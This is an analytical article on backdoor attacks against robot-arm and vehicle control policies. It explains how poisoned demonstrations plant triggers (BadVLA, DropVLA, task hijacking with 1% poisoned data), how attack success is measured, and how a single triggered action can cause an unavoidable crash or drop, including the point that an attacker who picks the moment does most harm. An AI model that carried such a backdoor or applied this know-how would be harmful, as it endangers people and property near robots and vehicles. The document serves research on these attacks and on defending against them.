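# Consequences of a single backdoor-triggered action in robots and vehicles

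## Backdoors, control loops and how damage is measured

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker hides in a machine-learning model during training and that appears only when a particular cue, the trigger, is present. The trigger can be an object, a mark in an image, a phrase or a physical situation. Ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor because the model works as its owner expects when the trigger is absent. A backdoored image classifier produces a wrong label, whereas a backdoored model that controls a robot arm or a car produces a wrong movement, which changes the scene the model has to deal with next. One bad movement can cause a crash or smash an object, but the model's next few actions can also happen to undo it within a fraction of a second.

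### An arm carrying a cup

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup of tea from a counter to a saucer. A camera films the table, and sensors in the joints measure the arm's pose. The policy is the learned function that maps these observations to the next action. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of attacks on robot policies, represents each action as seven numbers: three for how the hand's position changes, three for how its angle changes, and one for opening or closing the gripper. The motors carry out the action, the hand moves a few millimetres, and the camera and sensors provide a new observation. One pass through this cycle is a control step. If each step lasts 0.05 seconds, a six-second carry takes 120 steps.

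The cycle as a whole is the control loop, or closed loop. Write $s_t$ for the physical state at step $t$ (where the arm, the cup and everything else are), $o_t$ for the observation, $a_t$ for the action and $\pi$ for the policy. Then

$$o_t = h(s_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(o_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t),$$

where $h$ stands for the camera and sensors and $f$ for the physics. A wrong action enters through $f$ and from there passes into the next state, the next observation and the next action. The gap between the state that the arm reaches after a wrong action and the state that it would have reached without it is the state deviation.

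Many current policies predict an action chunk, a short sequence of actions that the robot carries out before the policy observes again. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of the field, *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, that this makes motion smoother and replanning less frequent. But with chunks of eight actions, the arm carries the cup for 0.4 seconds without a new image of the table. Xu, Shang and colleagues point out in *SilentDrift* that small errors add up inside a chunk, because each action is a displacement from the hand's current position and no new image arrives to reveal the drift. An error of 2 millimetres per step, all in one direction, puts the cup 1.6 centimetres off course by the end of an eight-action chunk.

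Most of the recent work concerns vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction such as "put the cup on the saucer" into robot actions. Developers usually train them to imitate recorded demonstrations, so an attacker who can slip altered demonstrations into the training data can plant a backdoor. Researchers mostly test them on LIBERO, a simulated set of tabletop tasks with four widely used suites of ten tasks each. CALVIN is a similar benchmark. LIBERO's test scenes nearly repeat its training scenes, so scores above 90% can reflect memorisation, as Li, Yin and colleagues report. This matters more here than in most uses of the benchmark, because a policy that has memorised a path may recover poorly after something knocks it off course.

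### From stop signs to robot arms

The standard description of a backdoored policy has two halves, which Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, write as

$$\pi^{bd}(\cdot \mid x) \approx \pi^{cl}(\cdot \mid x), \qquad \pi^{bd}(\cdot \mid f_\delta(x)) \approx \pi^{tar}(\cdot \mid f_\delta(x)).$$

On a clean input $x$, the backdoored policy $\pi^{bd}$ acts much like a policy without the backdoor, $\pi^{cl}$. On the same input with the trigger added, $f_\delta(x)$, it follows a target behaviour $\pi^{tar}$ that the attacker chose. (The function $f_\delta$ only inserts the trigger and is unrelated to the physics $f$ above.) The trigger may be instant, such as a patch in one image, or sequential, such as a pattern of movements over several steps. For the cup, the trigger might be a red sticker on the counter and the triggered action "open the gripper". This definition covers only what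 the policy outputs, not where the cup ends up.

The idea comes from image classification. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a detector of US traffic signs to mistake stop signs with a small sticker for speed-limit signs. With a yellow square as the trigger, the detector mislabelled 90.3% of the altered stop signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a detector without the backdoor. They also photographed a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it, and the model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The experiment did not involve a car, so it did not test the reasonable worry that a vehicle might then drive through the junction.

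Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, extended backdoors to reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error from rewards. They used a three-by-three-pixel patch as the trigger in six Atari games, and their targeted attacks required altering as few as 20,000 of 80 million training states. Later triggers looked less like added patches. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, used a rare but plausible arrangement of the scene. In a small grid world with rivers of lava, their trigger was a group of lava squares forming a cross. Over 1,000 episodes without the cross, the backdoored agent and one without a backdoor both scored about 95%. When the cross appeared, the backdoored agent walked into the lava.

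Backdoor attacks on VLAs followed in 2025. *BadVLA* (Zhou, Tie and colleagues, 2025) made robot-arm policies fail at their tasks when a patch, a mug or a stick came into view, and *DropVLA* (Zonghuan Xu and colleagues, 2025) targeted one kind of action, opening the gripper. *FlowHijack* (An, Luo and colleagues) extended backdoors to VLAs that generate smooth, continuous motions instead of choosing among discrete action codes. By November 2026, attacks were targeting whole tasks. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) altered 1% of the demonstrations and got four VLAs to carry out a different task from the instructed one, such as fetching a cup instead of a bowl, in an average of 78.2% of triggered runs across the four LIBERO suites.

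### Why a controller differs from a classifier

Gu and colleagues could score their sign detector one image at a time. A mistake on one photograph does not change the next, so the total damage is the number of mistakes. Damage from a controller cannot be counted this way, because its actions affect its later inputs. *TMT* (2026), a study of how to detect backdoors while a robot is running, explains that executing a policy's actions changes the environment and so determines what the policy observes afterwards. Two triggered actions of the same size can therefore do very different amounts of damage, depending on how the control loop responds to them.

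Researchers have opposing expectations about the effect of a single bad action. Some expect that it can ruin a run. Yu and colleagues warn that sequential decisions can amplify small shifts in behaviour into catastrophe, and Li, Yin and colleagues list compounding errors among the differences between robot safety and chatbot safety. In the lava world, one step onto the wrong square is enough to ruin a run. Others expect that feedback will usually repair one bad action. Zhou and colleagues describe this as an obstacle for the attacker, because a robot task often takes hundreds of steps, over which small perturbations "can be diluted or misaligned". Huang and colleagues stress that redirecting a robot to a new task takes sustained control through approach, grasp, transport and placement.

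These are mostly remarks from introductions, meant to motivate a method, and none of them rests on a measurement of one isolated action. Zhou and colleagues do show that, under the trigger, the robot's hand starts on its normal path and then drifts further and further away. But a physical trigger, such as a mug on the table, is still there after one control step, and a policy that keeps it in view can keep producing wrong actions. Drift under those conditions does not show whether one error grew or new ones occurred.

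The cup example shows how both expectations can be right. If the triggered action pushes the hand a centimetre to the left in the middle of the carry, the next image shows the cup slightly off course, the policy steers back, and after half a second the deviation is too small to see. If the same push comes as the cup passes half a centimetre to the right of a vase, the cup knocks the vase to the floor, even though the policy and trigger haven't changed. The physics and the policy together determine how fast a deviation grows or shrinks, and theory puts bounds on that rate, but whether the deviation causes damage also depends on what is nearby.

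### Four meanings of "success"

Papers on these attacks nearly always report an attack success rate. Li, Yin and colleagues define it broadly as the share of attempts that induce unsafe or incorrect behaviour, which leaves each research team to decide what counts. Teams have counted at least four different events as a success.

The narrowest measure of damage is whether the policy output the wrong action. Kiourti and colleagues counted how often the agent took the target action while the trigger was present. This is the clearest test of whether the backdoor works, but it doesn't measure what happened after the action.

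A second common measure is failure of the task, and *BadVLA* is the plainest example. Its formula is

$$ASR = \min\left(1,\ \left(1 - \frac{SR_w}{\widehat{SR}_w}\right)\cdot\frac{SR_{w/o}}{\widehat{SR}_{w/o}}\right)\cdot 100\%,$$

where $SR$ is the task success rate of the backdoored model, $\widehat{SR}$ that of an honest baseline, and the subscripts mean with and without the trigger. On the suite of long LIBERO tasks, the honest model succeeded in 96.7% of runs with or without a patch in the image. The backdoored model succeeded in 95.0% without the patch and in none with it. The attack success rate is then $(1 - 0) \times 95.0/96.7$, or 98.2%. Any failure counts. An arm that stops a centimetre short of the saucer when time runs out scores the same as one that hurls the cup across the room.

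The success rate on the original task can hide large differences in what a backdoor makes a robot physically do. *TMT* compared three backdoors on the same suite, and under the trigger this rate fell to 0%, 0.4% and 0%. BadVLA disorganised the arm's movements, DropVLA opened the gripper, and GoBA led the arm smoothly to a different goal. An existing anomaly detector flagged every BadVLA run but only 15% of the GoBA runs, presumably because a robot that performs the wrong task competently does not look anomalous.

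Tasks can also fail for reasons other than the attack. Li, Zhao and colleagues define one of their attack success rates as one minus the task success rate, and they warn that some of the failures it counts may come from the model's own limits. In their tests, one backdoored version of SpatialVLA, an open-source VLA, completed only 19% of the long LIBERO tasks with no trigger present. By that formula, an attack that did nothing would have an 81% success rate. Zhou and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by dividing by the baseline. For other attacks, Li, Zhao and colleagues used stricter tests of whether the arm stayed still throughout or performed the attacker's whole sequence. Their own attack produced the whole sequence 58.4% of the time on average in simulation, far below the near-perfect rates for mere disruption.

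A third measure, closer to what a bystander cares about, is the collision rate. The survey by Li, Yin and colleagues defines it as the number of unintended contacts in a run divided by the number of time steps, averaged over runs. This rate counts a brush against a napkin the same as a blow to someone's hand, a weakness the survey acknowledges.

Reinforcement learning studies usually measure damage in lost reward. Vyas and colleagues define the attack itself as a large fall in expected reward once the trigger is in the environment. Kiourti and colleagues report the same kind of fall, and also counted how many consecutive states the trigger had to stay on screen before the agent lost a life. That count comes closer than the other measures to showing how much wrong behaviour it takes to do harm.

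An invented run can be used to compare these measures. At step 60, the moving arm uncovers the red sticker for a single control step and then hides it. The policy outputs "open the gripper". The next action closes the fingers when they have barely begun to part, but the cup has already slipped by a centimetre. The cup's base hits a sugar bowl on the way to the saucer. The arm slows, steadies and sets the cup down at step 130 instead of step 120.

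There are four correct answers to whether the attack succeeded, depending on the measure. By the narrowest measure, the success rate is 100%, because the policy output the attacker's action the one time the trigger was present. Measured by task failure, the rate is zero, because the cup is on the saucer. The collision rate is 0.008, or one contact in 130 steps, and it would be the same if the cup had struck a child's fingers. If the reward is 1 for a delivered cup minus 0.001 per step, it fell from 0.88 to 0.87, which most researchers would dismiss as noise. A high attack success rate therefore supports no conclusion about crashes or drops unless the reader knows which event the researchers counted.

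### Other causes of a wrong action

Direct measurements of single triggered actions are scarce, and much of the evidence comes from robots and vehicles that went wrong for other reasons. One such cause is an adversarial patch, an image region that an attacker optimises to mislead a model nobody has tampered with. Gu and colleagues described adversarial inputs as bugs in non-malicious models, whereas an attacker installs a backdoor. Adversarial patches can be less reliable than backdoors because they depend on weaknesses that a given model may or may not have. When Li, Zhao and colleagues tried one adversarial patch attack on three VLAs, the average task failure rates were 100%, 55% and 25%. BadVLA's patch trigger, which each model had learned in training, produced failure rates between 98% and 100% on all three.

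Even without an attacker, a hardware fault such as a stuck motor, a frozen sensor or a late message can make a robot arm do something the policy never commanded. Ordinary disturbances, such as a bumped table, a change in light or a cup that is heavier than expected, can be enough to make a policy fail. Li, Yin and colleagues describe one set of tests that varied lighting, camera position, surrounding objects and wording. In those tests, seven VLAs averaged success rates between 12.4% and 0.5% on four tasks of increasing difficulty.

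Once a wrong command has reached the motors, its physical effect does not depend on its cause. A gripper that opens for 0.05 seconds lets the cup slip by the same amount whether the cause was a backdoor or a loose wire. Evidence from faults and bumps can therefore show how large a deviation an arm or a car survives. It is a weaker guide to the effects of timing, since faults occur at arbitrary moments while an attacker may pick the worst one. It is weakest on recovery, because an untampered policy corrects the error after a bump, whereas after a triggered action the tampered policy has to correct it, possibly with the sticker still in view.

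## Theory: how one wrong action changes the states that follow

What one triggered action costs depends on how well the run would have gone without it and how well the run can still go afterwards. Reinforcement learning has a standard function for each, V and Q. For a task of $H$ steps with reward $r_h$ at step $h$, Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, define them as

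$$V_h^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{h'=h}^{H} r_{h'}\,\Big|\,s_h=s\Big],\qquad Q_h^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{h'=h}^{H} r_{h'}\,\Big|\,s_h=s,\ a_h=a\Big].$$

V is the total reward that the policy $\pi$ collects on average from state $s$ onwards when it acts as usual. Q is the same average when the next action is $a$, whatever the policy would have chosen, and the policy acts as usual after that. If $\pi$ stands for the policy's normal behaviour, the cost of one triggered action is

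$$V^{\pi}(s)-Q^{\pi}(s,a).$$

In the earlier cup example, the reward is 1 for delivery minus 0.001 per step. Halfway through the carry, 60 steps remain, so V is 0.94 if the policy never fails from there. A sideways push that adds ten steps lowers the expected reward by 0.01, to 0.93. If opening the gripper at that point instead drops the cup nine times in ten, and a drop ends the run, Q is about 0.09, a loss of about 0.85. Opening the gripper a millimetre above the saucer lowers the expected reward by almost nothing.

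The definition assumes that the policy returns to normal after one step. A mug that stays in view breaks that assumption, but the costs of the separate actions still add up. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, compare two policies by switching from one to the other a single step at a time. With the normal policy $\pi$ and its triggered version $\pi^{bd}$, the same argument gives

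$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^{bd})=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim\pi^{bd}}\big[V_t^{\pi}(s_t)-Q_t^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)\big],$$

where $J$ is the expected reward of a whole run of $T$ steps. Steps at which the policy acts normally add nothing. But the sum runs over the states that the triggered policy actually reaches, so ten pushes can cost far more than ten times the first one: the tenth may be the one that takes the cup over the edge of the counter.

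V and Q also leave out anything the reward leaves out. If the reward counts only delivered cups and elapsed time, breaking a vase on the way carries no penalty.

### A loop that shrinks or grows an error

The simplest model of a control loop is linear. Let $x_t$ be the distance from the intended path and $u_t$ the correction that the policy commands, with

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t,\qquad u_t=-Kx_t,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x_{t+1}=(A-BK)\,x_t.$$

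$A$ describes what the physics does to a deviation when nobody corrects it, $B$ how strongly a command moves the state, and $K$ how hard the policy steers back. Now let a triggered action add an error $d$ to one command. The next state is off by $Bd$, and every later pass through the loop multiplies that deviation by $A-BK$. After $k$ steps it is

$$(A-BK)^{k-1}Bd.$$

With a single state variable and $Bd=1$ centimetre, a loop factor of 0.8 leaves an error of $0.8^9$, or 0.13 centimetres, after ten steps. A factor of 1.1 leaves 2.36 centimetres, and would turn a one-millimetre error into ten centimetres in about two and a half seconds.

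The physics can be identical in both cases. If $A=B=1$, an uncorrected cup stays equally far off course. A policy with $K=0.2$ removes a fifth of the deviation at each step, so the factor is 0.8. With $K=-0.1$, the policy steers slightly the wrong way and the factor is 1.1. With $K=2.1$, it steers the right way but far too hard. The factor is −1.1, and the cup swings from side to side, farther each time.

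Even if the error shrinks at every step, the cup can still hit a vase half a centimetre from the path. With the factor 0.8, the cup stays more than half a centimetre off course for the first four steps, or 0.2 seconds.

With more than one state variable, a deviation can also grow before it shrinks. Suppose the triggered action gives the cup a sideways speed of 1 centimetre per step, and the loop acts on position and speed as

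$$\begin{pmatrix}\text{position}\\ \text{speed}\end{pmatrix}_{t+1}=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&1\\0&0.8\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\text{position}\\ \text{speed}\end{pmatrix}_{t}.$$

On its own, each variable decays by a fifth per step. But the remaining speed keeps adding to the position error, which peaks at 2.05 centimetres after four or five steps and is still 1.3 centimetres after ten. The machine will hit an obstacle within that peak distance, even though the loop is stable in the textbook sense.

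Robots are not linear, but small deviations around a given path behave almost as if they were. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, write the approximation as

$$\delta x_{t+1}\approx(A_t+B_tK_t)\,\delta x_t+B_t\,\delta u_t,$$

where $K_t$ is the slope of the policy at step $t$ (hence the plus sign) and the matrices change along the path. An arm in free space and the same arm pressing a peg into a hole have different matrices. The approximation also requires that the error be small and the physics smooth, and the most damaging triggered actions tend to violate both conditions. When the gripper lets go of the cup, the hand's commands no longer move the cup at all. For the cup, $B$ has become zero, and no choice of $K$ catches it.

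### One mistake in T steps

Researchers have been trying to bound the damage from imitation errors since well before VLAs. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the extra cost can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a policy copies an expert $\pi^*$ and makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ in the states that the expert visits, and each step costs between 0 and 1. If $J$ now stands for total expected cost, then

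$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon.$$

At each of $T$ steps, the policy has a chance of about $\varepsilon$ of making its first mistake. It may then reach states that no demonstration covered, where nothing limits its errors, and it can lose 1 on every remaining step. If the policy is expected to make one mistake per run, $\varepsilon=1/T$ and the bound $\varepsilon T^2$ becomes $T$. For the 120-step carry, the bound is 120, whereas a classifier that mislabels one image in 120 loses 1 over those 120 images.

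Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which this effect actually occurs. A model predicts each item of a sequence from the previous one. In training it always sees the correct previous item, but in use it sees its own last output, so one error makes every later output wrong until a second error happens to flip it back. With 120 items and an error rate of 1 in 120, their formula gives about 34 wrong outputs on average.

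The sequence has no way back except luck, and most robot tasks offer something better. Ross and colleagues therefore added a number $u$, the most that any one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Their bound is

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\varepsilon,$$

with $\varepsilon$ now measured on the states that the learned policy itself reaches. At one expected mistake per run the extra cost is at most $u$. If the expert can get back to roughly where it would have been within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant. If a mistake is irreparable, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the new bound is no better than the old one. Foster and colleagues define the same quantity in terms of reward, as the largest value of $Q^{\pi^*}(s,\pi^*(s))-Q^{\pi^*}(s,a)$ over all states, actions and steps, and call it the recoverability parameter. It is the worst possible value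 of V − Q, computed for the expert.

That last qualification is serious for backdoors, because no expert takes over after a triggered action, and a policy trained only on clean demonstrations may never have seen a cup two centimetres off course. Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, a training method that addresses this by letting the learner run, asking the expert what to do in the states the learner reaches, and adding the answers to the training data. In later experiments consistent with this explanation, *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that errors grew strongly with task length under plain imitation and less under DAgger, which the study attributes to recoverability. It is still an open question how many tasks have a small $u$, and *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) describes recovery within a single step as often a very strong requirement.

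Foster and colleagues have also shown that the $T^2$ can be avoided. They prove that, with a different training loss and one policy shared across all time steps, plain imitation of a deterministic expert needs a number of demonstrations that grows only linearly with task length, or does not grow with it at all if the total reward is capped. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the policies did no worse as the runs got longer. However, these results offer little protection against a triggered action. In the bound, which is $R\log|\Pi|/n$ up to a constant, more demonstrations $n$ make failure rarer, but the factor $R$ still allows a failure to lose the entire reward. Making failures rarer offers little protection when an attacker can cause one directly.

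### Exponential growth, even in stable systems

Counting mistakes works when a policy picks from a short list of actions, but not when actions are continuous, because a learned policy almost never outputs exactly the expert's number. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives an example in which the learner's average error falls to $1/n$ after $n$ samples while 100% of its outputs remain inexact. With $\varepsilon=1$, the older bound guarantees only that the extra cost is below $T^2$, which is uninformative because a run's total cost is at most $T$.

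They ask instead how a small numerical error grows, and their answer is exponentially, in the worst case. What makes this surprising is that it can happen in systems that control theorists regard as extremely well behaved. Their definition of stability requires constants $C\ge1$ and $\rho<1$ such that, for any two starting states and any two series of commands,

$$\|x_{t+1}-x'_{t+1}\|\le C\rho^{t}\|x_1-x'_1\|+\sum_{k=1}^{t}C\rho^{\,t-k}\|u_k-u'_k\|.$$

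If the two runs differ only by one wrong command of size $d$ at step $k$, the deviation at step $t+1$ is at most $C\rho^{\,t-k}d$. This bound generalizes the linear result, and the constant $C$ allows for an early peak in the deviation. Simchowitz and colleagues require this stability both for the physics alone and for the physics under the expert's control.

Even so, they construct a family of tasks in which a learner can match the demonstrations to within an error of order $\varepsilon_n$, and yet any learner of a common type must, on at least one task in the family, incur an execution error of at least

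$$C_2\min\{1.05^{H}\varepsilon_n,\ 1/(ML^2)\},$$

where $L$ and $M$ limit how steep and how sharply curved the policy may be, and $C_2$ is a constant. Over 120 steps, $1.05^{H}$ is about 350.

The expert's corrections suit the actual machine, but the learner doesn't know exactly which machine it has. Simchowitz and colleagues describe two machines that behave identically along the demonstrated path but differently to the side of it, so the demonstrations don't show how to correct a sideways deviation. For one setting of their construction, a policy that matches the demonstrations multiplies such a deviation at each step by $|1.5+a|$ on one machine and $|a-0.875|$ on the other, where $a$ is the policy's own sideways reaction. Choosing $a=-1.5$ cancels the deviation on the first machine but multiplies it by 2.375 per step on the second. The best compromise, $a=-0.3125$, multiplies it by about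 1.19 per step on both, so it grows more than fivefold in ten steps. Sending no commands would keep both machines stable but wouldn't reproduce the demonstrations.

This bound comes closest to the case of a single triggered action, because the argument needs only one initial deviation, after which the learned policy's own attempts at correction increase the error.

The proof assumes that the learner doesn't know the physics and can't practise, and that the demonstrations cover only a narrow set of states. It also assumes that the policy is smooth, depends only on the current state, and has randomness, if any, that doesn't depend on that state. The construction no longer works without any one of these three restrictions on the policy. But when the physics is unstable without control, as with a broom balanced on a fingertip, Simchowitz and colleagues prove a growth factor of $2^{H}$, up to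 a cap, for every learning algorithm that has only the expert's demonstrations. Rounding actions to discrete codes, as some VLAs do, doesn't always prevent compounding errors. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) finds that the deviations caused by rounding can accumulate without limit if the system isn't stable enough.

In simulations of the stable construction, ordinary imitation showed the predicted growth in error. Error during execution rose during training while error on held-out demonstrations fell, so a developer who tracked only the held-out error would have thought the policy was improving. Random commands beat every learned policy because their errors died away without correction.

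### What the remedies do

Action chunks did better in the same simulations. So did diffusion policies, which generate an action by gradually removing noise from a random one. According to Zhang and colleagues, chunks help because the policy can't react while a chunk plays out, so it can't make a deviation worse, and stable physics shrinks the deviation in the meantime. They prove that sufficiently long chunks keep execution error within a constant multiple of demonstration error, however long the task. The necessary length grows only with the logarithm of the system's constants. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) also finds that chunks reduce compounding errors, but that this is only one of several reasons for their success.

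The guarantee holds only if the physical system is stable without the policy. On robot arms, this stability usually comes from a fast low-level controller that pulls the hand towards a commanded position. Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, calculates that the error bounds are loosest when this controller is stiff and lightly damped, and tightest when it is compliant and heavily damped.

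Chunking keeps a policy from making corrections until the chunk ends. This helps when the corrections would do harm, but after a triggered action it can delay corrections that would have helped. If the trigger corrupts the whole chunk, the arm carries out every wrong action in it.

Broader training data addresses the cause more directly. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that when demonstrations spread out enough around the expert's path, the performance gap between plain imitation and the expert grows at most in proportion to $H$, even if the system is unstable without control. Zhang and colleagues get a similar benefit by adding random noise to some of the expert's commands as the robot executes them, while recording the command the expert intended. The training data therefore pairs slightly wrong states with the right corrections. The researchers also keep some noise-free demonstrations,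 because noise alone shifts the path the policy learns. The mathematical guarantee requires small noise, so the method trains the policy to recover from small disturbances, and a triggered action can be a much larger one.

### Worst cases and ordinary states

The exponential bounds prove that for each learning method of the given type, there is some system on which errors grow exponentially. They don't establish whether a kitchen robot resembles that system. The number $u$ has a different weakness, because it is a maximum and can be far above the average. Suppose a wrong action in a 120-step task causes 100 units of harm at one fragile step and 1 unit at any other. Then $u$ is 100, but a trigger that appears at a random step causes 1.8 units on average. An attacker who can choose the moment can cause the full 100 units, but one who leaves a mug on the table as a trigger, without controlling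 when the robot sees it, will usually cause only 1.

Measurements at ordinary states look much less dramatic than the worst cases, but they aren't very reassuring about feedback. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) added one random error to the hand's movement at each of thousands of states in 12 simulated manipulation tasks. The policies had no backdoors, and the errors were about as large as a policy's usual prediction error. Goyal compared each disturbed run with an undisturbed one over the next 24 steps, and counted a deviation as growing or shrinking only if the fitted trend was statistically clear and amounted to at least a doubling or halving.

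When the arm replayed its remaining actions without using new observations, the deviation neither grew nor shrank at the large majority of states. It grew at between 3% and 31% of states, depending on the task and the source of the states, and shrank at no more than 5.5%. In an object-lifting task, the median growth rate was 0.015 per step, which makes a deviation about 1.4 times as large after 24 steps. Growth of 5% per step would have more than tripled it.

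In the lifting task, the disturbed run separated quickly from the undisturbed one and then stayed at roughly the same distance. That distance counted as growing for 69.7% of states over the first eight steps, compared with 21.1% over the full 24. The error did not keep growing, and feedback did not erase it, which suggests that a single loop factor such as 0.8 or 1.1 describes a real task poorly.

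Letting the policy look again at every step often stopped the growth but rarely produced clear shrinking, which occurred in only 3 to 88 states per task. Goyal attributes this to training on clean demonstrations, which teach a policy very little about getting back on course. The result gives less reason to expect that feedback will repair a triggered action by default, at least for policies trained this way.

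The effect of an error also depends on its kind. In *DyQ-VLA*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) repeatedly disturbed a VLA by the same amount at a fixed step and found that the effect grew, shrank or persisted as the run went on. Errors in the hand's position scattered widely around a steady average, while errors in its angle drifted slowly in one direction. If the robot is holding a full cup of tea, the angle error is worse because the tilt keeps increasing.

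Neither experiment measured V − Q. Goyal recorded distances over 24 steps, but a lasting deviation of one centimetre is harmless in mid-air and makes a task fail if it ends with hanging a tool on a hook. Estimating V − Q would require a simulator that can restart from a saved state. From that state, an experimenter would run the task to its end many times with the policy's own action and many times with the triggered one, then subtract the second average reward from the first.

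## Calculations: when a collision or a drop can no longer be prevented

In some states, mechanics alone determines how a run will end. *The region of inevitable collision*, a section of LaValle's textbook on motion planning, gives the example of a robotic vehicle travelling at 100 km/h towards a large wall two metres away. The vehicle will reach the wall in 0.07 seconds, while a hard stop from that speed takes almost 50 metres. Even before it touches the wall, every action still open to it ends in a crash. If a backdoor activates at this point, V − Q is almost zero, because V is already about as low as Q. V − Q was large for the earlier action that used up the vehicle's remaining room to stop.

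### States with no way out

Fraichard and Asama's *Inevitable collision states* defines such a state, also called an unavoidable-collision state, as one from which a collision eventually occurs whatever trajectory the system follows. This depends on how both the machine and the obstacles move, so distance alone is a poor guide to whether a collision can still be avoided. LaValle notes that at low speeds these states are nearly the same as the states in which the machine is already touching something, but their number grows dramatically as speed rises. According to *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), even a state at a considerable distance from a moving obstacle may already be unsafe.

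Control theorists find these states by working backwards from the bad outcome. Chen, Herbert and colleagues (2016), in *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems*, start from a target set $\mathcal{T}$, which could contain every state in which a car touches a wall. They then ask which earlier states lead there, and the question has two versions:

$$\bar{\mathcal{R}}(t)=\{z:\exists u(\cdot),\ \exists s\in[t,0],\ \zeta(s;z,t,u(\cdot))\in\mathcal{T}\},$$

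$$\bar{\mathcal{A}}(t)=\{z:\forall u(\cdot),\ \exists s\in[t,0],\ \zeta(s;z,t,u(\cdot))\in\mathcal{T}\}.$$

Here $z$ is the state at time $t$, which is negative because the clock runs up to zero. $u(\cdot)$ is a series of future commands, and $\zeta$ is the state that those commands produce at time $s$. $\bar{\mathcal{R}}$ is the set of states from which some series of commands leads to a crash, and $\bar{\mathcal{A}}$ is the set from which every series does. A car doing 20 m/s at 100 metres from a wide wall is in $\bar{\mathcal{R}}$, since it could drive on, but not in $\bar{\mathcal{A}}$, since it could brake. At 20 metres it is in both.

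Strictly speaking, these are backward reachable tubes. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal et al., 2017) defines a backward reachable set as the states that lead to the target at exactly the end of a time window, and a tube as the states that lead to it at any moment within the window. A cup that knocks against a vase and keeps moving would appear in the tube but might be missing from the set, so safety calculations should use the tube. The window must also be long enough to include the collision. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² from 20 m/s, starting 20 metres from the wall, hits it after 1.4 seconds, so a half-second window would miss the crash. Fraichard and Asama's definition has no time limit.

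With $f$ for the physics, as before, and a window long enough to catch every crash, the states in which one action $a$ removes the last way out are

$$\{s:\ s\notin\bar{\mathcal{A}},\ f(s,a)\in\bar{\mathcal{A}}\}.$$

If a triggered action occurs in one of these states, the crash is certain, however well the policy behaves afterwards. In other states, the outcome depends on the policy. $\bar{\mathcal{A}}$ covers every series of commands that a perfect driver could try, but a deployed policy sends only one, and may steer the wrong way even when escape is easy. The calculation therefore gives a minimum for the damage.

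If the trigger stays in view, it may cause further wrong actions, which a calculation can treat as a hostile disturbance. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) computes the states from which a system will fail under the worst disturbance within given limits, whatever its controller does. This set of states is at least as large as the set without a disturbance.

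Proving that no escape exists is harder than proving that one does. One successful manoeuvre proves that a car can escape, but if a simulated car fails to escape by braking, by swerving left or by swerving right, some combination of the three might still have worked. *Determining the Nonexistence of Evasive Trajectories for Collision Avoidance Systems* addresses this by computing a deliberately oversized set that includes every state the car could reach without a collision. If this set is empty, a collision is certain.

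### A car that accelerates before it brakes

School mechanics is enough to calculate when a car on a straight road can no longer avoid a collision. Suppose the car travels at speed $v$ towards a fixed obstacle that it can't steer around. A trigger makes the policy accelerate the car at rate $a$ for a time $\tau$, then the policy returns to normal and brakes at rate $b$ until the car stops.

While it accelerates, the car covers $v\tau+a\tau^2/2$. Its speed is then $v+a\tau$, and a car that brakes at rate $b$ stops within its speed squared divided by $2b$. To avoid the obstacle, the car therefore needs a gap of

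$$d=v\tau+\frac{a\tau^2}{2}+\frac{(v+a\tau)^2}{2b}.$$

If a car accelerates at $a=3$ m/s² for $\tau=0.5$ seconds and then brakes at $b=8$ m/s², roughly a hard stop on a dry road, it needs 39.3 metres to stop from an initial speed of 20 m/s (72 km/h). It would need 35.0 metres if it coasted for that half second instead. From 5 m/s, the distances are 5.5 and 4.1 metres.

Subtracting the coasting distance, $v\tau+v^2/(2b)$, leaves the extra distance that the acceleration costs:

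$$\Delta d=\frac{a\tau}{b}\,v+\frac{a\tau^2}{2}\left(1+\frac{a}{b}\right).$$

The $v^2$ terms cancel, so the extra distance grows linearly with speed. In this example it is $0.19v+0.52$ metres, and each additional 10 m/s adds 1.9 metres.

If the trigger lasts for a single control step of 0.05 seconds, the extra distance at 20 m/s is only about 0.4 metres, which decides the outcome only when the car is already near the boundary between stopping and crashing. If the gap at the moment of the trigger is equally likely to be anything from 26 to 64 metres, and the car always brakes right after the step, accelerating instead of coasting for that step turns a stop into a crash in 1% of runs.

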